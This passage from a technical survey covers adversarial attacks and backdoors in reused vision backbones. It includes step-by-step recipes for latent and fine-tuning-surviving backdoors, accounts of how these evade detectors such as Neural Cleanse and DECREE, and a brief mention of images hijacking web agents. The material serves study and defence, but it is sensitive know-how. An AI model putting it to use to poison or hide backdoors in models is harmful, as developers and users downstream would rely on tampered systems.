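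| AlexNet segmentation model | VGG-16 detector (2007) | 68.88% | 68.62% |

A perturbation made on a segmentation network harmed a detector with the same architecture more than a perturbation made on a detector with a different architecture did. Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations are closely tied to architecture. But two VGG-16 models of that period probably also started from the same weights, since developers usually began with a public ImageNet network. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, so either the shared architecture or shared starting weights could explain the results. Shared training images are a less likely cause, because perturbations still transferred strongly between two ZF detectors trained on entirely separate images, with one detector's score falling from 56.03% to 25.40%.

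Later evidence suggests that sharing an architecture isn't enough for an attack to transfer. Pulfer and colleagues attacked 18 vision transformers, including several with the same architecture and size but different pretraining methods. Perturbations made on one backbone rarely worked well on another. Transfer was more likely, though still inconsistent, between backbones of different sizes pretrained by the same method. Different pretraining methods may teach different features, so this doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights either. The results do agree with the medical-image experiments of Bortsova and colleagues, where pretraining both networks on ImageNet could greatly improve transfer, even between different architectures.

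An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can also add up perturbations from several networks. Xie and colleagues combined perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation models and lowered a ResNet-101 detector's score from 80.20% to 64.52%. The best single perturbation lowered it only to 73.86%.

### Attacking several tasks with one image

Many tasks can share one frozen backbone, so an attacker can disrupt all of them with the same altered image. Pulfer and colleagues attached separate classification and segmentation heads to a small frozen DINOv2 and compared attacks on its features with attacks on each finished model.

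| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Classification output | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation output | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Backbone's whole-image token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Backbone's patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Attacking the patch tokens was nearly as harmful as attacking each task directly, and it did not require either task's head. When the attack targeted the segmentation output instead, the classifier still labeled two in five images correctly. On a larger DINOv2, the patch-token attack damaged segmentation slightly more than the attack designed for it, reducing mIoU to 7.5% rather than 8.9%.

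The same approach worked on image retrieval, where a system must find other pictures of a given building. With the small DINOv2, the score on easy searches fell from 82.1 to 0.6 mAP. The largest version did slightly better, falling from 85.2 to 7.4.

The team also tested image captioning and visual question answering by attacking PaliGemma, which combines an image encoder with a much larger language model. The attacker only had to perturb the encoder's features, without running the language model. CIDEr, a standard caption score, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 41.6% on questions with more open answers, but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because guesses on those are often right.

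Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attack the backbone's attention as well as its features. An attention matrix records how much each token draws on every other token. Their attack multiplies the matrices for the clean and altered images entry by entry, sums the products and changes the image to make the sum small. If a token gives two others weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the sum for an unchanged image is 0.68. Swapping the weights lowers it to 0.32, and the token then draws mostly on a part of the image it had largely ignored.

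With a budget of only 2/255, the combined attack on attention and features fooled three transformer classifiers on 97.4% to 98.4% of images, compared with 83.5% to 86.4% for attacking attention alone. But Silva and colleagues report that disrupting attention works better against captioning, segmentation and depth estimation (predicting how far away each part of a scene is). These tasks depend on where things are in the picture, while classification and retrieval depend more on the overall features.

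### Detectors of AI-generated images

Programs that try to distinguish AI-generated images from photographs often consist of a small head on a frozen public backbone. The attack used by Arakelyan and colleagues, which pushes the backbone's features away from their original values, is only moderately effective against these programs. The head may rely on directions in the feature space that the attack leaves largely intact.

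In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a stand-in head, which learns to place the features of real images near an encoded version of the sentence "this image is real" and those of generated images near "this image is fake". The attacker then runs PGD for 14 steps with a budget of 8/255 to move each image away from its true description and towards the other. The success rates below count only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

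| Attack | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the backbone's features away | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Stand-in head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box PGD on the finished detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Attacks using the stand-in head were nearly as successful as the white-box attack on all three backbones. On CLIP, the attacker needed to know little about the real head. The success rate stayed at 98% or more whether the detector's head had one, two or three layers, and also when the attacker trained the stand-in on only 100 real and 100 generated images. Training the stand-in on a different dataset from the detector's lowered the success rate to 85%. When the attacker also didn't know how the developer had altered the training images, the rate fell to 70%.

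Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to the stability of its features. The attack may also have used too few steps, since even the white-box version reached only 62%. Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps at the same nominal budget and reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to almost zero, so DINOv2 is not robust in general.

The attack worked much better when the attacker had the correct backbone. It then succeeded 99% of the time or more, while perturbations transferred between the CLIP and Swin detectors about 56% of the time. Perturbations made on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time, and those made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%.

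A similar pattern appears in web agents, AI systems that look at web pages and act on them for a user. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks carried over to closely related models more than 80% of the time, but to models from other families less than 25% of the time.

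## When the reused weights themselves have been tampered with

An attacker can alter a pretrained model before anyone downloads it, so that models built on it react to a chosen pattern, called the trigger. This hidden reaction is called a backdoor. Without the trigger, these models behave normally, so a developer who tests their accuracy on ordinary images will usually notice nothing.

An attacker can perturb an image with only a copy of the public weights, but must be able to make faint changes across much of the picture. Planting a backdoor requires getting developers to download a tampered file, after which a sticker on a road sign can be enough to trigger it. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) attributes both weaknesses to the fact that retraining usually leaves the reused layers close to the published ones.

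### BadNets: from US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a Faster R-CNN detector of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs by adding mislabelled training images of signs with stickers on them. In one version, the detector mistook more than 90% of stickered stop signs for speed-limit signs. It did the same, with 95% confidence, for a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. In another version, the wrong labels were random, and accuracy on signs with a yellow square fell to 1.3%.

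Gu and colleagues then reused a backdoored network for Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting developer might. They kept the convolutional layers, increased the number of classes from three to five, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

In the US network, the attackers found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. The attackers scaled up the weights leading into these neurons before releasing the US network, to strengthen the backdoor.

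| Swedish network built on | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the unstrengthened backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points. It also lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because the sticker hides part of the sign, so the backdoor itself probably accounts for about 11 points. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches the strengthened versions, which were also less accurate on clean images than the unstrengthened one.

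Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the backdoor's trigger in a simpler network for handwritten digits, but none in the traffic-sign network. They think this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. A developer who kept only the first layer or two might not inherit the whole detector.

### Latent backdoors: tying the trigger to features

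The Swedish network made more mistakes when it saw the trigger, but the attacker couldn't choose which ones. A backdoor that points to an old label is no use once the developer has replaced the head. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, solved this by tying the trigger to the features of the class the attacker wants, at a layer the developer is likely to freeze. The class doesn't have to be among the pretrained model's labels. Their "latent backdoor" works as follows:

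1. Collect some images of the target, such as a particular politician, and of other people. Temporarily retrain the model to recognise them.
2. Choose an inner layer $K$. Compute a small square pattern that, when pasted into the corner of any image, brings the features at layer $K$ close to the target's.
3. Adjust the weights to bring them closer still.
4. Put the original last layer back, so the target no longer appears among the labels.
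5. Release the model with advice to freeze at least the first $K$ layers.

In step 3, the attacker minimises

$$\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\, D\big(T_K(A(x)),\, \phi\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, $A(x)$ is the image with the trigger, $T_K$ gives the features at layer $K$, $\phi$ is the target's typical features and $D$ measures the difference. The first term keeps the model accurate, while the second plants the backdoor. If a developer later adds the politician as a class, the new head learns to recognise those features and therefore responds to the trigger too.

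This is a form of feature imitation, but because the attacker can also change the weights, one pattern works on nearly all images.

| Task | Layers frozen | Success, several target images | Success, one target image | Clean accuracy, tampered / untampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% / 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% / 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% / 97.4% |
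| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% / 90.4% |

(The accuracies are for the attack with several target images, of which the attacker had between 3 and 50.)

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once and wait to see which target becomes useful. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time with one politician as the target, and still worked about 60% of the time with nine.

The method was much less effective when Yao and colleagues tied the trigger to earlier layers. The earliest layer that worked well was the last convolutional or first fully connected layer, depending on the task. They attribute the weaker effect to the very large number of values in early layers, which also makes it difficult to imitate their features. A detector that freezes only its stem and first residual stage would therefore probably not inherit this kind of backdoor.

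### BadEncoder: backdoors without labels

Self-supervised backbones have no class labels for a trigger to point to. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, needed only a set of unlabelled pictures and as little as one reference image $r$ of the target class. Starting from a clean backbone $f$, they trained a tampered copy $f'$ to maximise

$$\underbrace{s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)}_{\text{trigger resembles target}} + \lambda_1\, \underbrace{s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)}_{\text{target stays put}} + \lambda_2\, \underbrace{s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)}_{\text{clean images stay put}}$$

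averaged over the unlabelled pictures $x$. Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $x\oplus e$ is a picture with the trigger added. All three terms matter. In a test on a small backbone, the full attack succeeded on 99.73% of images, but removing the middle term reduced this to 59.15%, and removing either of the others reduced it to about 9%.

Jia and colleagues applied this attack to a backbone that Google had pretrained on ImageNet. Their trigger was a white square in the corner that covered 5% of the image. They then trained new heads on the frozen backbone to classify traffic signs, everyday objects and house numbers. The trigger produced the chosen label on 98.9% to 99.99% of images, compared with 5% to 32% for models with a clean backbone. Without the trigger, accuracy was as good as with the clean backbone. Results on CLIP were similar.

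The attack depends on the downstream model classifying the reference image correctly. In the small-backbone test, one photograph of a truck gave a 99.73% success rate, while two others that the model misclassified gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three raised the rate to 99.24%, so an attacker can guard against picking a misclassified image by collecting a few more.

### Backdoors in object detectors

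A backdoor that works in a classifier may disappear when a developer reuses the backbone for object detection. In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, froze them and built Faster R-CNN detectors on top. The attacker wanted the detector to draw a box labelled "banana" around the trigger. With the BadNets method, the trigger worked 99.99% of the time in the classifier but 0.03% in the detector. BadEncoder's rate fell from 73.71% to 0.40% in a similar test with a self-supervised backbone.

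Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why a detector may ignore a trigger designed for a classifier. First, different tasks rely on different high-level features. Second, ordinary poisoning teaches the network to link the target label with the whole picture, including the background, whereas a detector classifies each region separately. They therefore gave the trigger the texture of a banana, since tasks share low-level features such as texture, and trained the classifier on the trigger alone against a white background. With 1,300 such images, 0.1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time in a detector trained on ImageNet's bounding boxes. On COCO, the success rate was 87% to 99%, depending on the target object.

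Some of the "banana" boxes counted in these rates might have appeared without any backdoor, because the trigger has a banana texture and the main results don't include a clean detector shown the same trigger. The detectors also had fully frozen backbones, unlike those that common libraries build by default.

### How much fine-tuning removes

Retraining the layers that contain a backdoor can erase it. When Yao and colleagues tied a trigger to layer 14 of their face model and then also retrained any earlier layer, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. Retraining more layers also made the model less accurate, because they had little data.

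Later tests show that this depends on the kind of backdoor. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to repair backdoored ImageNet ResNet-50s using 1% of the clean data. The table gives the share of triggered images that still received the attacker's label. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images hardly activate and then fine-tunes the rest.

| Trigger | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
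|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.98% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Artificial reflection (Refool) | 97.7% | 92.3% | 48.5% |
| Faint overlaid image (Blend) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

These networks kept their original task. Adapting a backbone to a new task with more data would probably change the weights further and might remove more of the tampering.

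Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed a backdoor to survive full fine-tuning for a new task. The attacker guesses the task, collects similar images and fine-tunes several copies of the backbone to imitate the developer's fine-tuning. The attacker then computes a trigger that works on all the copies, trains the backbone on the task and the backdoor together, and finally trains the backbone not to react to the trigger. The developer's ordinary fine-tuning brings the reaction back.

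On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify 45 kinds of aerial scene, the trigger's success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87% afterwards. The 2019 latent backdoor reached only 2%. These rates exclude images that belonged to the target class or that the model had assigned to it without the trigger. In a harder test, the attacker had images from one aerial dataset and the developer fine-tuned every layer on another.

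| Backbone | Poison-then-Hide | Best older targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 | 39.7% | 5.3% |

Jin and colleagues think the backdoor survives because it uses the same features as the task, so fine-tuning does little to remove it. Consistent with this, among backbones with similarly strong backdoors, those that had learned the task better before release tended to have higher attack success rates after fine-tuning. The attacker still needs a good guess about the developer's data. When the attacker prepared for house numbers and the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 0.04%, although both datasets contain the same ten digits.

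An attacker can also put the backdoor in the weights that fine-tuning changes least. Ban and Dong attacked the first layer for the same reason. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this approach to robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. After fine-tuning on clean data, its backdoor worked 79.8% of the time on real-world tasks, compared with 36.6% for an earlier method.

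Developers can't use clean accuracy to judge whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor in the fully connected layers of several networks and tests the effect of retraining those layers on clean data equal to about 1% of the training set. One small convolutional network almost fully recovered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a single pass through the data, but its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after 20 passes. On traffic signs, the same retraining reduced the backdoor's success rate in that type of network from 75.0% to 4.9%.

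Distillation, which trains a new network to copy the old one's outputs on clean images, is a more thorough option. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it reduced all four backdoors in the repair table to below 1%, because the clean images don't contain their triggers. But a backdoor that Lee and colleagues designed survived at about 96%. Its trigger is a pattern common in ordinary photographs, so the new network learns the attacker's label from clean images. This backdoor also disappeared when the images used for copying included none from the target class.

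### Pruning and detection

Pruning has had limited success against backdoors designed for reuse. Yao and colleagues had to remove a quarter of the neurons before pruning began to help against the latent backdoor, and accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Pruning the Poison-then-Hide ResNet-50 before fine-tuning lowered the trigger's success rate from 87% to 60%. Pruning it after fine-tuning lowered the rate to 20% but cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning restored the accuracy, but the trigger's success rate rose back to 48%.

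Many detection methods try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all images to that class, and it flags a class whose pattern is unusually small. It needs the target label, so it can't check a pretrained model that lacks that class. It also failed to detect latent backdoors and BadEncoder in downstream models. Yao and colleagues think it misses latent backdoors because it searches for a link from pixels to labels, while the attack ties the trigger to internal features.

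DECREE needs no labels because it searches for triggers using the backbone's features. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, the 2023 paper that introduced it, reports more than 95% accuracy in most tests. But when Jin and colleagues tried it on ten ResNet-50s with their backdoor, five before fine-tuning and five after, it detected none. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the ten but didn't list the true target among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE probably failed because it looks for compact triggers, while the Poison-then-Hide trigger is a faint pattern that can cover the whole image.

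*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a more specialised detector, did better. It searches for faint patterns across the whole image, and in its own tests it detected 94% of backdoored CLIP models, with some false alarms. When Jin and colleagues adapted it to their attack, it flagged all five of their CLIP models. Repairing the models with the reconstructed trigger reduced the backdoor's success to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%. The detector works only on CLIP, so it doesn't help with an ordinary ImageNet ResNet.

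### What model repositories check

In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of pretrained models. Its main protection was a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it is computed from. The official download script checked the hash, but 22 of the linked model pages didn't list one. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, probably because its publisher had forgotten to update the hash, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. Anyone could also edit the Zoo's wiki to add a model or change a link.

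They recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which confirm who published a file. This survey is too old to show what today's repositories check, but hashes and signatures still have the same limits. Both can reveal that someone replaced a trusted publisher's file, but not that the publisher added a backdoor or failed to notice one. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a backdoor to a well-known model and offers it on a lookalike site. The attacker can supply a valid hash, so a developer also has to check that the hash comes from the original publisher.

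## Defences and what they cost

A developer who has checked that a backbone is genuine still inherits its ordinary weaknesses. The developer can start from a backbone that resists perturbations, or change the finished model's weights so much that attacks made on the public weights no longer work. A developer who can do neither can alter each image before it reaches the backbone. Some tests of these defences gave the attacker the finished model's weights, while others used only perturbations made on the public network, which are much easier to withstand.

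### Training the backbone on perturbed images

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights to find perturbations that roughly maximize the loss. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The network comes to rely less on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, because those patterns are no longer useful.

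The extra PGD steps slow training. According to Li and colleagues, adversarial training on ImageNet usually takes three or four times as long as ordinary training. Developers can avoid this extra training time by downloading robust ImageNet networks that several research groups have released.

Adversarially robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, but they aren't necessarily worse starting points for new models. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared the two on 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object). Models built from the robust networks did as well as those built from ordinary ones, or better. The comparison used clean images, so it doesn't show whether the new models are robust too.

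### Robust object detectors

Li and colleagues tested this on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, using the PASCAL VOC dataset. Their attacker had the finished detector's weights and knew how the developer had trained it. A 20-step PGD attack aimed at the class labels, with a budget of 8/255, cut an undefended detector's AP50 from 80.4 to 0.1.

Earlier defences started from an ordinary backbone and used adversarial training only during detection training. When the team reproduced this approach, AP50 was 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under attack. Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet backbone and changing the training settings raised the scores to 69.7 and 32.2.

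The table separates the effect of the backbone from that of the settings. SGD and AdamW are two standard procedures for updating weights, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves them. Every detector listed was adversarially trained on VOC.

| Starting backbone | Procedure | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | SGD | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 |
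| From a detector trained on clean VOC images | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust ImageNet | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

With SGD at the full learning rate, the robust backbone scored 10 points higher under attack than the VOC-trained one and 13 points higher than the ordinary ImageNet one. The new settings added 5 points on clean images but only 3.2 under attack, so most of the extra robustness came from the backbone.

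Training can undo the advantage of a robust backbone. With AdamW at the full learning rate, the detector with the robust backbone scored 21.2 under attack, barely above the 20.0 it scored with the VOC-trained backbone and the same settings. Freezing the robust backbone raised the score to 30.0, close to the best result. A developer can therefore keep most of the benefit by freezing the backbone, although the rest of this detector still needed adversarial training.

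That training took about as long as ordinary training because Li and colleagues used FreeAT, a shortcut that repeats each batch several times and uses every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. A full version with ten PGD steps per update took about ten times as long and scored almost the same, at 68.9 clean and 32.4 attacked. Developers can adjust the balance between clean and attacked scores by changing the number of repeats. Two repeats gave 75.7 clean and 25.7 attacked, compared with 69.7 and 32.2 for four.

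The larger drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, where the best recipe scored 10.7 points below the undefended detector. On COCO, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean AP50 fell from 62.2 to 49.3, while AP50 under attack rose from 0.1 to 25.5. The defended detector still did poorly on small objects under attack, scoring only 5.6 on COCO's stricter mAP metric.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the type of detector. Three very different detectors with the same robust ResNet-50 scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack on COCO. With a robust ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size, they scored between 31.7 and 32.4.

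An attacker can use a public backbone to prepare perturbations even if the backbone is robust. Li and colleagues tested this on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector with the robust ResNet-50. Perturbations made on two other detectors with the same backbone lowered its AP50 from 49.1 to about 34. Those made on detectors with the ConvNeXt backbone lowered it to between 35.3 and 35.9. Sharing a backbone gave the attacker only a small advantage in this test, though every detector in the comparison was adversarially trained.

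### Keeping robustness while learning a new task

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether developers with too little data or computing power for their own adversarial training can inherit robustness by training on clean images alone. The researchers froze a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR images. They then attacked the finished model with 20-step PGD, using its weights and a perturbation budget of 5/255. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack.

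| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, new last layer | 90.49% / 0.01% | 72.84% / 0.05% |
| Robust backbone, new last layer | 88.33% / 22.66% | 68.88% / 15.21% |
| Adversarial training from scratch on the new task | 82.00% / 53.11% | 59.90% / 29.54% |

Using the robust backbone lowered clean accuracy by two to four points, and the new models had about half the robustness of those trained from scratch on perturbed images, or a little less. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, training a new last layer on the frozen robust backbone was more accurate, both on clean images and under attack, than adversarial fine-tuning of the same backbone, and took about a third of the computation. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness.

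Retraining more layers on clean images can erase the robustness a model inherited. Shafahi and colleagues took a robust CIFAR-10 network of 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of it on the same dataset, starting with the last block. Accuracy under attack stayed at about 46% when they retrained only the final blocks, then dropped suddenly as they included earlier ones and eventually reached zero.

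Shafahi and colleagues tried to preserve robustness by fine-tuning the whole network with a penalty for moving its final features away from the robust originals. For a CIFAR-100 network adapted to CIFAR-10, they report 79.35% accuracy on clean images and 17.61% under attack at a budget of 8/255. Freezing all but the last layer gave 72.05% and 17.70%. A much weaker penalty raised clean accuracy to 89.07%, but accuracy under attack fell to 0.61%.

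The same study shows that testing with PGD alone can overstate a model's robustness. When the researchers put five hidden layers on top of an ordinary backbone instead of a single layer, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 6.61%. The Carlini–Wagner attack brought it back to 0%, so the extra layers had not made the model more robust. The researchers suspect that the loss had become almost flat, which left PGD with no useful slope to follow.

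Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, changed both pretraining and fine-tuning. During adversarial pretraining, they penalise the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its perturbed version, measured at the last layer the developer will freeze. During fine-tuning, which uses only clean images, they limit how much each retrained layer can amplify any difference that remains. A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch a difference by at most $\sigma(W)$, its largest singular value, so they replace the weights with

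$$W_* = \beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad 0<\beta\le 1$$

With $\beta = 0.4$, a feature difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.04 or less. Shrinking the weights of an already trained network would achieve little, because the gaps between class scores would shrink too. The layers therefore have to learn the new task within the limit.

Chen and colleagues adapted a CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 and attacked it using its own weights, with 100 steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 8/255. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

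| Blocks retrained | Robust backbone, plain fine-tuning | Amplification limit | Limit and feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 83.2% / 25.2% | 83.7% / 26.3% | 85.5% / 28.5% |
| Last 6 | 86.9% / 25.4% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 87.8% / 30.9% |
| Last 8 | 90.8% / 18.5% | 90.9% / 30.0% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

The limit helped most when the team retrained the most layers. With eight blocks retrained, it raised accuracy under attack by more than 11 points without lowering clean accuracy. The feature penalty added two to three points with four or six blocks retrained and nothing with eight. It is also harder to use, because whoever pretrains the backbone must know in advance which layers the developer will freeze.

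In tests on other datasets, plain fine-tuning of a robust network gave 30.25% accuracy under attack on traffic signs and 11.52% on house numbers. The full method raised these to 47.34% and 21.65%, while Shafahi and colleagues' penalty did worse than plain fine-tuning on both datasets. These tests all used classifiers of small images, so it is unclear how well the full method would work on a detector with an ImageNet backbone.

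Chen and colleagues improved robustness further by locking the batch normalisation settings. When they stopped fine-tuning from changing the learned scale and offset in the retrained layers, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.36% to 17.41%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point. Keeping the stored means and variances fixed in the frozen layers also helped, though it sometimes reduced clean accuracy more. Detection libraries that already lock these settings may therefore help preserve a backbone's robustness.

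### Estimating how much robustness will pass on

A developer can estimate how well a robust backbone suits a new task before training anything. For a single linear layer on a frozen backbone $g$, with the standard classification loss, Nern and colleagues proved that the average rise in loss under attack is at most

$$2\,\max_j\|W_j\|\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|$$

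where $W_j$ holds the new layer's weights for class $j$. The second factor is the average feature shift described earlier. On the Intel Image dataset, one robust ImageNet backbone had a shift of 2.75 and the largest weight norm was 1.4, so the ceiling was 7.7. The loss actually rose by 0.14.

This ceiling is too loose to serve as a guarantee, but the feature shift is a useful warning sign. Measuring it takes only the backbone and some unlabelled images. This backbone's shift was 1.27 on ImageNet, so a much larger value on new images suggests that the frozen backbone will pass on little robustness.

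Nern and colleagues also compared this approach with full fine-tuning. The cells give clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Robust backbone and new task | Feature shift before fine-tuning | New last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |
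| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, whose features were stable on the new images, full fine-tuning destroyed most of the robustness, as Shafahi and colleagues also found. The ImageNet backbone's frozen features were unstable on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and retraining them helped. A large shift may therefore be a reason to fine-tune, but two backbones and a few tasks are too little evidence for a firm rule.

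### Moving away from the public weights

If the attacker has only the pretrained model, a developer can defend the downstream model by making its features differ from the pretrained model's. Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2018 against their own feature imitation attack. They trained the downstream model to do its task while keeping its features at least a set distance from those of the pretrained model. An image that imitates a target's features in the pretrained model then no longer does so in the downstream model. They found that this defended against their attack and made the pretrained model harder to identify. But the developer has to retrain layers that would otherwise stay frozen.

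Chin and colleagues went further with Renofeation, which discards the pretrained weights and keeps only what the network can learn from the pretrained features:

1. Give every layer of the new model random weights.
2. Train it on the new task, with a penalty when its features on the training images differ from the pretrained model's.
3. During training, randomly switch off 10% of the feature maps, a technique called dropout.
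4. Average the weights from many points in the training run.

Dropout and averaging keep the new model from copying the pretrained features too exactly. The table shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate, for ResNet-50. The attack and its large budget are the same as in the team's tests of fine-tuned models. DELTA fine-tunes the pretrained weights with the same kind of feature penalty.

| Task | DELTA | Renofeation | From scratch |
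|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 90.1% / 94.7% | 83.6% / 5.1% | 72.6% / 6.3% |
| Birds | 82.0% / 32.3% | 79.3% / 4.0% | 70.5% / 7.5% |
| Actions | 81.9% / 91.9% | 84.0% / 3.3% | 53.5% / 6.1% |
| Indoor scenes | 79.9% / 84.7% | 80.7% / 7.1% | 59.1% / 6.1% |
| Flowers | 96.6% / 24.8% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 85.9% / 2.2% |

Renofeation cut the average attack success rate to 4.4%, from 65.7% with DELTA. The gain over plain fine-tuning would probably be smaller, because DELTA keeps the new model closer to the pretrained one than plain fine-tuning does. On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 74% of the time against DELTA and 56% against plain fine-tuning.

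Starting from random weights alone was not enough. When Chin and colleagues left out dropout and averaging, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 7% for the full method. A model can evidently pick up some of the weakness by copying the pretrained network's features, even without starting from that network's weights.

Renofeation took at least three times as many training steps as fine-tuning (90,000 instead of 30,000). It was also less accurate on the dog dataset, perhaps because ImageNet contains all of the dataset's breeds and the pretrained weights already distinguish them well. It can also lose more accuracy than other methods when there is less data. The ResNet-18 version was slightly more accurate than DELTA when trained on all the bird images, but 1.7 points less accurate when trained on a third of them.

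The attacker in these tests had only the pretrained model. As in the four-pixel example, changing the weights can make a perturbation computed on the old ones less effective without making the network harder to attack directly. An attacker who obtains the new weights, or estimates the gradient by submitting enough images, can compute a new perturbation, as AutoAttack did against the networks that Zhang, Sang and colleagues trained from scratch.

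Renofeation defended against the borrowed attack much better than adversarial training that started from ordinary weights. Adding adversarial training to DELTA lowered the attack's average success rate on ResNet-18 only from 74% to 55%. The comparison favours Renofeation, which was built for exactly this attacker, and does not test an attacker with full access.

### Dithering and blurring the image

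Very large backbones are expensive to retrain, and a developer may depend on one that must stay unchanged. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) instead alter the image before it reaches the backbone, using Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a method from printing that reproduces a picture with few colour levels.

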